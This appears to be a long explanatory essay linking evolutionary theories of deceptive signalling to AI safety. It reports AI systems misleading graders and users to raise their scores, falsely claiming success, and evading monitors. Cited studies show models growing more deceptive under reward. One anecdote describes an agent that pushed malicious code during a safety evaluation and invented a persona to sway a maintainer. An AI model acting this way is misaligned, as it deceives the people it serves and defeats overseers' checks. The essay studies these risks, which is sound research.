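### Defining deception by its place in a population

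Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2011 that a use of a signal is deceptive if the signalling would break down when that use became more common. The bluffing child fits well, since parents at the hybrid equilibrium do no better by giving food than by keeping it, and any further bluffing would make keeping it the better choice. Fallis and Lewis report that Manolo Martínez made the idea more precise in 2015. In his version, a use is deceptive if making it universal would lead receivers that had distinguished between signals to respond to all of them in the same way.

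Fallis and Lewis object that honest uses can also change how receivers respond. In a variant of their mating game, amphibious females say "amphibious" seven times in nine and "terrestrial" otherwise, and terrestrial females do the reverse. Males go to the beach whichever signal they hear. If amphibious females told the truth more than eight times in nine, males would start to believe the signal and go to the water. Honest signalling would then undermine the arrangement, so it would count as deceptive on Fallis and Lewis's reading of Godfrey-Smith.

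They call it deception when an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", because the signal lowers the probability of her true type from a third to two-ninths. That verdict is also open to question, because the male goes to the beach whichever signal he gets. The false signal therefore gains her nothing extra, and selection neither favours nor removes it.

In *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter looks instead for individuals that depart from common usage. A sender misuses a signal if receivers, who know only how the average sender uses it, underestimate how likely the true state is and overestimate how likely a false one is. Misuse is deceptive if the sender gains from it and the receiver loses.

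His definition treats two versions of the hybrid equilibrium differently, even though parents see the same share of false signals in both. In one, some children always signal and the rest signal only when needy. A signaller of the first kind has a 90% chance of being healthy, compared with 80% for signallers in general, so its bluffs are misuse. In the other, every healthy child bluffs 44% of the time, so no child departs from the average and none deceives.

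In *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), Martínez raised a different objection. He treats sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel that can carry only limited information, each with its own measure of which errors matter. Some fully cooperative ways of sharing the channel meet Skyrms's conditions for deception. For instance, if there are three states and two signals, one signal has to cover two states, and it will raise the probability of a state that does not obtain, however helpful the sender is.

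### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte drop costs and benefits from the definition altogether. In their 2017 account, a state of an organism, such as a signal or a colour pattern, is deceptive if:

1. it has the function of causing a misinformative state in another organism, or of stopping it from acquiring some information, and
2. it leads to a misinformative state.

A trait's function here means the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but selection favoured hearts because they pump. An alarm call given in error misinforms the flock, but that is not the call's function. Hoverfly stripes do have the function of misinforming birds, because striped flies survived more often when birds mistook them for wasps. Human intentions can also give an act a function, so the definition of deception covers lies.

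Artiga and Paternotte argue that recent selection is enough to give a deceptive trait a function, even if the trait doesn't last long because receivers keep adapting to it. They admit that there is no principled way to say how recent the selection must be.

Birch's main objection concerns "misinformative". If it has Skyrms's sense, a helpful sender with too few signals is a deceiver again. His own definition looks at why the receiver responds. A signal sent in state X is deceptive if:

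1. it elicits some behaviour in the receiver,
2. the receiver behaves that way because doing so pays in a different state, which the signal makes more probable,
3. the sender uses the signal as part of a strategy, and
4. selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of how receivers respond in X.

A parent feeds a begging child because feeding needy children benefits the parent, so a healthy child that begs deceives the parent. A helpful sender that uses one signal for two states does not deceive the receiver, because the receiver's response has evolved to suit both states.

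Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, responded by changing their definition. A deceptive trait now has the function of causing a false representation by partly copying something else. It needn't copy a particular thing, since some caterpillars resemble snakes in general rather than any one species. Hiding the truth alone no longer counts, so two defended butterflies that look alike do not deceive a bird. The drawback is that the receiver must represent the world in some minimal way. Artiga and Paternotte are unsure whether bacteria do, and if bacteria don't, they can't be deceived.

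Krstić has since applied the functional approach to people. In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), he argues that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, even if the person does not intend to mislead. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he explains that Artiga and Paternotte's arguments helped turn him away from his earlier view that deception is a kind of manipulation.

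### What an artificial agent would need

The table applies these definitions to two artificial senders. One is an animat whose false food calls evolved in a population of senders and receivers. The other is a program written to announce food it has not found.

| Definition | Requirement | Evolved animat | Hand-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Intentions in the sender, beliefs in the receiver | No | No, though its programmer has intentions |
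| Skyrms | Signals linked to states, and payoffs for both sides | Yes | Payoffs only if someone assigns them |
| McWhirter | The same, plus a common usage to depart from | Yes | Only if it joins a population of senders |
| Birch | A strategy that selection has maintained, and a receiver whose response has its own history | Yes | Not on the sender's side |
| Artiga and Paternotte (2023) | A function, and a receiver that can represent the world | Function yes, representation doubtful in the simplest | Function borrowed from the programmer's intention |

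An animat has interests in the sense these definitions need, because its payoffs determine which strategies the program copies. In de Bourcier and Wheeler's world, nobody had to assign the payoffs. By contrast, a number labelled "payoff" in a hand-written program may affect nothing. If that program misleads people, we would naturally conclude that its author deceived them or made a mistake. But a hand-written program could acquire its own history of selection, for example if people kept copying one version of a sales script because customers believed its false claims.

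Claims about function are also unusually easy to test in simulations, because a researcher can rerun evolution with receivers that cannot perceive the signal. Noble's comparison with blind animats came close to this test, and gave little reason to think that weak animats' aggressive openings had evolved to mislead. In Avida, looking poisonous had no deceptive function for mimics whose predators did not avoid poisonous prey, although it protected mimics elsewhere.

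A population's history also matters for Floreano's unrelated robots, which evolved to light up far from food while others still approached the lights. If robots light up mainly where there is no food, a light lowers the probability that food is there. Judged by current frequencies, it raises the probability of the true state, so it isn't misinformation in Skyrms's sense. Birch's second condition fails for the same reason, unless we take the probabilities from the period when approaching lights still helped robots find food. Artiga and Paternotte's definition handles the case more easily if the robots' networks contain a state that evolved to track food, because a light that triggers that state where there is no food causes a false representation.

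## Does deception without intent matter for AI safety?

Companies train chatbots and other AI systems partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the system to produce more of the kinds that score well. The scorer may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI model. A system trained this way could come to mislead its scorer without intending to, much as hoverflies came to mislead birds. Researchers disagree about whether safety work should look for misleading behaviour regardless of its cause, or whether intention makes an important difference.

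### The argument from training

The case for a functional notion has three premises:

1. Training makes behaviour that scores well more common.
2. Sometimes a system scores better by misleading the scorer than by informing it, and training then makes misleading outputs more common.
3. A person who acts on a false output suffers the same harm whether or not the system intended it.

If these claims are true, safety researchers should test whether a system's outputs mislead people in ways that training rewards, and they don't need to establish what the system intends first.

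In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They argue that even someone who thinks a language model only plays roles or predicts the next word can ask whether it regularly leaves people with false beliefs. In one of their examples, programs in a digital evolution experiment evolved to "play dead" during a test designed to remove fast-replicating variants.

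Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a warning similar to the second premise in Toronto in November 2026. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton said such training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He described an AI agent that posted malicious code to a public software project during a safety evaluation, then invented a second persona to persuade the project's human maintainer to accept it. This agent misled someone who was blocking its task, so the second premise should cover anyone whose response affects the score.

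A small calculation shows when the second premise holds. Suppose a system has failed at a task. It scores *h* if it admits this. If it claims success, it scores 1 when the grader believes it and loses *P* when the grader catches it, which happens with probability *q*. The false claim scores better on average if

*q* < (1 − *h*) / (1 + *P*).

If false claims carry no penalty and admitting failure earns no credit, false claims do better unless the grader catches every one. With a penalty of 3, the grader has to catch more than 25% of them for honesty to do better, or more than 12.5% if admitting failure also earns half marks. Training can reinforce only what a system already does at least occasionally, and models that learned from human writing already make plenty of false claims.

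The third premise is true, but harm alone gives no reason to single out deception, because an honest mistake about the dose of a drug is as harmful as a deceptive statement about it. A better reason is that training should make falsehoods that raise a system's score more common, especially where the scorer cannot detect them, whereas ordinary mistakes should become rarer as the system improves.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, propose three signs that distinguish deception from ordinary errors such as invented citations. The false statement becomes more likely when the system has more to gain from it, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. Researchers can measure all three without knowing what the system intends. The survey's formal definition still relies on mental states, however, because it requires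 the receiver's belief to differ from the system's own. The problem with Park and colleagues' definition is that it is very broad. They apply it to models that learned to imitate human text and so repeat popular myths, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Such a model's training score may not depend on whether anyone believes the myth.

### Why intention might matter

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in AI through intention, using causal games, which are diagrams of how decisions and chance events affect each agent's payoff. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if:

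1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision,
2. the receiver falsely believes the claim, and
3. the sender does not believe it.

Belief and intent in this sense are still facts about behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that the claim was false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been content to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

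In their example, an agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and either defends its position or retreats. An opponent sees the move but not the strength, and wants to attack only a weak agent. The agent gets 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. At equilibrium the agent always defends, and the opponent would attack only if the agent retreated. A weak agent therefore gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak agent would get 3 by retreating. It therefore defends to prevent an attack, and so counts as deceiving the opponent.

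Skyrms's informational test, by contrast, does not classify the signal as deceptive. Strong and weak agents both defend, so seeing an agent defend leaves the probability that it is strong at 90%. The signal carries no information and so cannot carry misinformation. The choice of definition therefore affects which systems a safety test would flag.

Knowing whether a system intends to deceive may also help predict what it will do in new situations. A system with a fixed habit of claiming success will mislead people only where the habit applies. One that chooses its words according to what each listener will believe could mislead people in situations it never met in training. To tell the two apart, researchers could make the listener respond the same way whatever the system says, and see whether the system changes what it says. This resembles the test of function in which a researcher reruns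 evolution with receivers that cannot perceive the signal. If birds stopped noticing hoverflies' stripes, though, a lineage might lose them only over many generations, and no single hoverfly would lose its own. Similarly, a habit might disappear only after retraining, while a system that misleads for a purpose could change at once.

The answer may also affect who is responsible. If a model repeats misleading behaviour that its training rewarded, the people who chose the reward are the obvious ones to blame. Blame is harder to assign if the model finds a new way to mislead people that nobody rewarded or foresaw.

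The right remedy may also depend on intention. Sahbane and colleagues tested two remedies in very small games. In the first, they trained the sender as if it could not influence the receiver. The sender became honest in the game above but learned nothing in a second game, where it could score only by telling the receiver about a hidden number. In the second remedy, they checked each new strategy against the definition of deception and rejected the deceptive ones. This produced honest, useful senders in both games, but the check had to examine every possible situation, and the receiver's strategy never changed.

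### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers thought a breakthrough was near. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs.

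Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and clear theories, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one well-known study, models underperformed on tests of dangerous knowledge after researchers instructed or trained them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. For Summerfield and colleagues, an agent deceives only if it privately keeps an accurate representation of what it misstates.

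This criticism applies most directly to claims about intention, but claims about function also need controls. To show that a model misleads people because misleading is rewarded, researchers should compare it with a model trained identically except that misleading is not rewarded. Noble's blind animats served a similar purpose. Christiano's story about the software project is also a single case, so it shows what an agent can do but not how often agents do it. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their analogy is imperfect in one respect, because AI systems are quickly becoming more capable. They do not dismiss the possibility of scheming, and they want better evidence because the risk could be serious.

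### Misleading behaviour learned from reward

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. Another AI model played 20 audience members, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. One method trained each model on the winning messages, and the other also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI model then checked new messages against the source material. The table shows the percentage it flagged as misleading.

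| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Misleading content increased in every case except Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains extended beyond the simulated audience.

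These results only partly support the second premise. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won barely more than half of their contests with the untrained model's, so the false claims can't have won it many sales. El and Zou also did not train a model on randomly picked messages, which would have shown how much any further training affects accuracy.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a similar effect in bargaining. AI agents became deceptive even though they were rewarded only for the value of the deals they made. When a single trained model played both sides, the two sides together ended up worse off than before training.

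In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, while the client, another AI model, saw only the bidders' messages. After a session, each bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. All six models then won more often and deceived more, even when nobody had mentioned deception. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 48% of contracts, up from 6%, and made deceptive claims in 78% of its turns, up from 64%.

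Ying and colleagues did not test whether deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, although they call it one. Each bidder rewrote its instructions only once, no population of bidders competed to reproduce, and the client never became more sceptical. Every model had already made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before the rewriting, so the experiment shows that deception increased, not that it emerged. Deception was also not the only way to win. When the researchers steered the rewriting towards honesty, Google's Gemini won every contract, although about 40% of its turns still contained deceptive claims.

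Other studies measure how honest models are before any training in the game itself. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compares what 18 models say they will do in simple games with what they then do. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests models as advisers whose interests differ from those of the person they advise.

### Selection among language-model agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to natural selection. Each population had 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Over 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic problems and earned 100 units for any answer. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The researchers ran each version of the market ten times.

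In one version, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents lost units for every token (roughly a word or part of a word) they wrote. Their output fell by about half, and accuracy fell to 10%. In a control where agents disappeared at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. Rewriting the instructions did not by itself lower accuracy, so selection explains the fall.

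The agents could not have been scheming, because nobody told them how the market worked or how they had done, and they had no memory. Their wrong answers were not deceptive in the functional sense either, because they spread by being short, and the market paid for them whether or not anyone believed them. A buyer would still have received wrong answers 90% of the time, so a safety test for deception alone would miss this failure.

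Other selection experiments with language models concern cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let the better-scoring half of a group survive each generation of a game about giving. Pilgrim and colleagues report that generosity in this game grew over ten generations with one model, fell with another and showed no reliable trend with a third. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who copy more successful users' choice of AI assistant. None of these experiments had language-model senders and receivers evolve in response to each other, as Noble's and Bullock's much simpler agents did.

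### How far the analogy with evolution goes

Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside one model, without a population of rivals. This difference from evolution may not matter much for very simple learners, because under some learning rules the probability of choosing a response changes, on average, just as a strategy's share of the population does under replicator dynamics. Large models are less predictable because the same internal numbers affect many behaviours, so rewarding one behaviour can change others.

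A bigger difference is how receivers respond to deception. An animal that believes too many false signals leaves fewer offspring, so receivers evolve to be more sceptical. In the begging game where signalling barely reduces the signaller's fitness, bluffing stays limited only because parents ignore some signals. A grading model isn't penalised for accepting a false answer, and it becomes harder to fool only if its developers notice and retrain it. Users may never find out that an answer was false. We therefore can't assume that deception by AI systems will settle at a level their receivers can tolerate.

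Benefit is also harder to define for a model, since it has no offspring. Researchers could measure benefit by the reward the model received in training, its chances of staying in use, or its progress towards whatever goal best explains its behaviour. These measures can conflict. For example, a false claim of success may have earned reward in training but later drive away users who discover it. Reward is the relevant measure for the argument from training because it shapes the model's behaviour.

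Two explanations for honest animal signals, kinship and the difficulty of faking a signal, apply poorly to AI models. Models have no genetic relatives, although a shared score can give them a common interest, as it did for Floreano's unrelated robots when whole colonies succeeded or failed together. And a model can write a confident false answer about as easily as a true one, so polish is not a hard-to-fake signal of accuracy.

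Aligned payoffs carry over better. Developers could reward a model when a user's problem is actually solved, rather than when the user is pleased with the answer, much as MacLennan and Burghardt rewarded senders only for correct responses. Penalties carry over too, because under the formula above a false claim only has to score worse than an honest one, and the honest one needs no penalty.

Independent checks make penalties more effective. If two graders each miss 20% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same claims, 20% do. Developers can also choose to keep checking signals once lies become rare, whereas animals tend to stop.

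Chen and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can favour deception that the monitor does not detect. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

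## What can an evolutionary simulation establish about honesty?

When honest signalling evolves in a computer, a researcher might conclude that honesty can evolve, that it will last, that it is likely to evolve, or that it explains how real starlings beg. Each conclusion needs different evidence:

- To show that honesty is possible, a single run can be enough, provided that the program does what its designer intended and a control shows that the signals carry information. MacLennan and Burghardt's control was to scramble the public symbol.
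- To show that honesty is stable, a researcher can calculate whether any mutant would do better, or start with an honest population and let mutants appear. Both methods cover only the strategies that the model includes.
- To show that honesty is likely, researchers need many runs from many starting populations, and some reason to think that real populations began in similar ways.
- To explain a real animal's honesty, they need measurements showing that the animal meets the model's conditions, and a successful prediction that rival explanations do not share.

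Showing that honesty does not evolve takes more runs than showing that it can. Noble ran his food game 25 times from each kind of start at each pair of payoffs. If none of 25 runs produces honesty, the chance of honesty in any one run could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. Noble's evidence is stronger than a single set of 25 runs because neighbouring payoffs gave the same result.

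### Artificial worlds

Some early artificial life researchers built simulated worlds and reported what evolved in them. In his 1997 paper, Bullock called this practice "theoretically bankrupt". A naturalist can use observations of birds to support or challenge evolutionary theory, but someone watching a simulated world built without any theory in mind learns only what its creator failed to foresee. In Bullock's view, resemblances to nature help only if the researcher predicted them, because otherwise they are either coincidences or part of the design.

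Bullock therefore wanted researchers to state a hypothesis before running a simulation. He built his own to test whether populations that began with random behaviour would reach the honest equilibria he had calculated. But his rule, applied strictly, would exclude one of his most useful findings, the fluctuating mixture of Honest and Bluffer, which his calculation had not predicted. A more workable rule would let researchers treat an unexpected result as a new hypothesis and test it with further runs or on animals.

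Other researchers hoped that simulations could supply facts about life itself. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had asked whether evolution would produce similar creatures if it started again. In *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, Bedau (1998) proposed "computational thought experiments" as a new method for philosophy. He believed that running a suitable simulation many times could answer Gould's question.

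Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, explain the difficulty with a story from the complexity scientist John Casti. Casti wanted to know whether an underdog had won the Super Bowl by luck, so he replayed the match many times in a computer game. The underdog usually won again. But the programmers might have adjusted the game to match the real result. Even if they wrote it before the match, their beliefs about the teams shaped the simulated results, so Casti may have learned more about the programmers than about the teams.

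All scientific data depend on theory to some extent, but simulation results depend on it more than most. Neuroscientists use magnetic pulses to disrupt small areas of healthy brains and treat the effects as evidence about brain damage. They have to assume that the pulse acts enough like an injury, but they are studying a real brain. Someone who simulates begging in birds has to define the chicks, the parents and the value of the food. The results are facts about that model, and applying them to real birds requires separate evidence.

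### Thought experiments that need explaining

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, describe a more modest role for simulations. As with a thought experiment, we use a simulation to work out what would follow from an imagined situation, but it is not obvious how the consequences follow from the premises. The researcher has to find out why the result occurred, usually by changing parts of the model and running it again.

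In *An Introduction to Agent Based Modelling and Simulation of Social Processes*, Srbljinović and Škunca (2003) advise that when a result conflicts with what we expected, we should question both the theory and the intuitions that guided us. Noble's food game gave reason to question the Krebs and Dawkins prediction about costly signals, because costly persuasion evolved where both parties gained.

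*The View From Elsewhere* (Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues, 2002) reports a workshop at which the philosopher Michael Wheeler rejected the comparison between simulations and thought experiments. He argued that thought experiments take place in the imagination, and that simulations are closer to mathematical models. The advantage of simulations is that they can drop assumptions made for mathematical convenience, such as infinite populations and random mating. On either view, a simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, and biologists still have to check those assumptions against real animals.

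Philosophers of science have since discussed opacity more widely. Beisbart (2021) traces much of the interest to Paul Humphreys, who argued, roughly, that the link between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque because nobody can know all the computational steps.

In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock explains why researchers who build simulations often stop before they understand their results. To solve equations, a modeller has to work through the relationships between the variables, and the solution may be a simple inequality such as *a* < *b*. A researcher can get a simulation working without that effort, but must then work out the inequality from thousands of data points. Some put off this work, some declare the system too complex to explain, and some settle for accurate predictions.

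A simulation can lead to better theory even when it is only partly understood. In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price used a simple computer simulation to solve their first published ESS model, and within a year Maynard Smith could analyse similar models mathematically.

Researchers can explain a simulation by building it up in stages, as Di Paolo did with his food-sharing model. Noble and colleagues could tell from those stages that the extra sharing needed both separate individuals and locations in space, since neither produced it alone.

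### A game and its simulation

Harris and Bullock combined the two methods in 2002 to show what a simulation could add to Hurd's two-state game. They made a response worth 100 to every sender. Hurd's condition, CL > V > CH, then predicts that honesty will last if signalling costs low-state senders more than 100 and high-state senders less, and that it will disappear as soon as the low-state cost falls below 100.

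The game has four costs, one for each signal in each state. Harris and Bullock gave each cost nine possible values between −100 and 100 and tried all 6,561 combinations, with 20 runs of 1,000 generations each. The program chose each parent by drawing two agents and taking the one with the higher score. Each of the two digits that coded a strategy had a 3% chance of changing.

Honesty evolved where Hurd's condition predicted it. Only the difference in cost between the two signals affected the outcome, as the calculation also implied. But honesty declined gradually at the predicted boundary. Where signals were costly but could still benefit both kinds of sender, and benefited high-state senders more, some honest signalling appeared in 50–75% of populations.

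Harris and Bullock counted a strategy as favoured if more than 37 of the 100 senders used it at the end, since random choice would give about 25. This test treats senders as independent, but senders with a common ancestor tend to use the same strategy, so a count can exceed 37 by chance more often than the test allows. But the effect is probably real, because chance alone would not have concentrated honesty in the region where high-state senders gained more.

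In one run, signalling cost high-state senders 25 and low-state senders 75. Honest senders, Bluffers and Believers rose and later crashed together. Harris and Bullock argue that Bluffers make the signal less useful until receivers abandon it. That explanation seems incomplete, because receivers in this game lose nothing by believing bluffs.

Under the simulation's payoffs, honest senders do better than both Bluffers and Cynics when Believers outnumber Non-Believers by 25 to 75 among the 100 receivers. When the margin exceeds 75, Bluffers do best and spread. Belief then brings receivers little benefit, so mutation and chance can reduce the number of Believers. If this explanation is right, how long honesty lasts depends partly on the simulation's high mutation rate.

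Mutation also explains why Believers were common in some populations made up mostly of Cynics. Mutation kept producing a few senders that signalled, and Believers did better than other receivers whenever more of those senders were honest than misleading.

### Stability and likelihood

According to Huttegger and Zollman, biologists like stability calculations partly because the results don't seem to depend on the details of evolution. A biologist can find an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) without knowing the mutation rate, the population size or who meets whom, but those details can determine whether a population reaches it.

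In a game where sender and receiver have identical interests, the only evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs) are perfect codes shared by the whole population. Zollman simulated agents playing such a game with their neighbours on a grid, and every run ended with two codes side by side. That outcome persisted even though it is not an ESS. Adding mutation to the replicator equations can eliminate outcomes in which communication is incomplete, but only at some mutation rates.

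Maynard Smith recognised that biologists would have to study change as well as stability when a game has several evolutionarily stable strategies or none. In 1982 he knew of no realistic game without one. Biologists have since found two, in which strategies beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors: the mating behaviour of male side-blotched lizards, and toxin production in some bacteria. The endless cycles in some signalling simulations are therefore not obviously artefacts.

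Honest signalling can be the only ESS in the Sir Philip Sidney game under a conflict of interest, so an ESS analysis alone would not show that many simulated populations never reach it. Huttegger and Zollman conclude that if a signal's cost makes honesty stable only by making it hard to evolve, cost probably does not explain honesty in nature.

That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a rare change can become common if populations have many chances to make it and seldom reverse it. Suppose a silent population has a 0.3% chance of becoming honest in every 1,000 generations, and never goes back. Half of such populations would be honest after about 230,000 generations. To estimate how common honesty should be, we need to know how easily populations lose it as well as how easily they gain it.

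### Choices that change the answer

A simulator must also settle many details that the theory leaves open, and several of these have changed the results of signalling models. The starting population mattered in Bullock's grid simulation, where honest populations stayed honest at costs that prevented many random populations from becoming honest. It also matters whether receivers can opt out. Noble's receivers could avoid the cost of a trip by ignoring every call, whereas Harris and Bullock's had to respond to every sender.

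Kane and Zollman gave each signal a single fixed cost and found that low-cost, partly honest signals usually won, but Bullock let signals vary continuously and found an advantage for larger ones. De Bourcier and Wheeler gave their simulated animals a built-in channel for signalling aggression, while Noble's contestants had to signal through their movements and did not evolve reliable signals. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith saw communication between parties with no common interest, but a mutation rate of 0.5% was enough to end all of it.

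When Noble and Cliff replicated MacLennan and Burghardt's experiment, even changing the order of turns changed a result. At the 2001 workshop, Anil Seth passed on a warning from ecology that a model with many adjustable settings can produce whatever its designer wants. The best protection is to vary the settings whose values are uncertain and report which results still hold.

### Testing the models on animals

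The models' predictions have had mixed success. Bacteria signalled less at low relatedness, as theory predicted, but did not evolve the predicted coercion. The standard models of begging predicted that it would substantially reduce nestlings' fitness, but begging takes them little energy. This counts against those models unless begging greatly reduces fitness in some other way, such as by attracting predators.

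But we cannot tell which alternative is right just from finding that signalling reduces fitness only slightly. Biologists would also expect this if relatives can signal without losing fitness, if only liars lose fitness, if parents limit how often a chick may beg, or if signalling is only partly honest.

Models of partial honesty make more specific predictions. Healthy chicks sometimes beg in a hybrid equilibrium because bluffing benefits them as much as staying silent, whereas in a noisy honest population they sometimes beg by mistake. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger suggested looking for individuals that consistently differ in how they signal. That test could miss a hybrid equilibrium in which every healthy chick bluffs equally often, and could misclassify a few error-prone chicks as bluffers.

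A better test might compare populations that differ in how common need is. The table uses the begging example from the earlier sections, with an assumed 10% of healthy chicks in the noisy population begging by mistake.

| | 10% of chicks are needy | 5% of chicks are needy |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid: healthy chicks that beg | 44% | 21% |
| Hybrid: begging chicks that are needy | 20% | 20% |
| Noisy honesty: healthy chicks that beg | 10% | 10% |
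| Noisy honesty: begging chicks that are needy | 53% | 34% |

At a hybrid equilibrium, bluffing adjusts until parents do equally well whether or not they respond, so begging is equally reliable however common need is. Under noisy honesty, the error rate stays the same, so begging becomes less reliable as need becomes rarer. Parents still gain by responding under noisy honesty, so they should respond every time, whereas at a hybrid equilibrium they should ignore some begging.

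The comparison works only if both populations have had time to adjust, by evolving or learning, to their own level of need. The researcher would also have to sample each population repeatedly, because the share of bluffers can swing widely around its predicted value. The hardest part may be identifying the healthy chicks, since that requires a measure of need that does not rely on begging.
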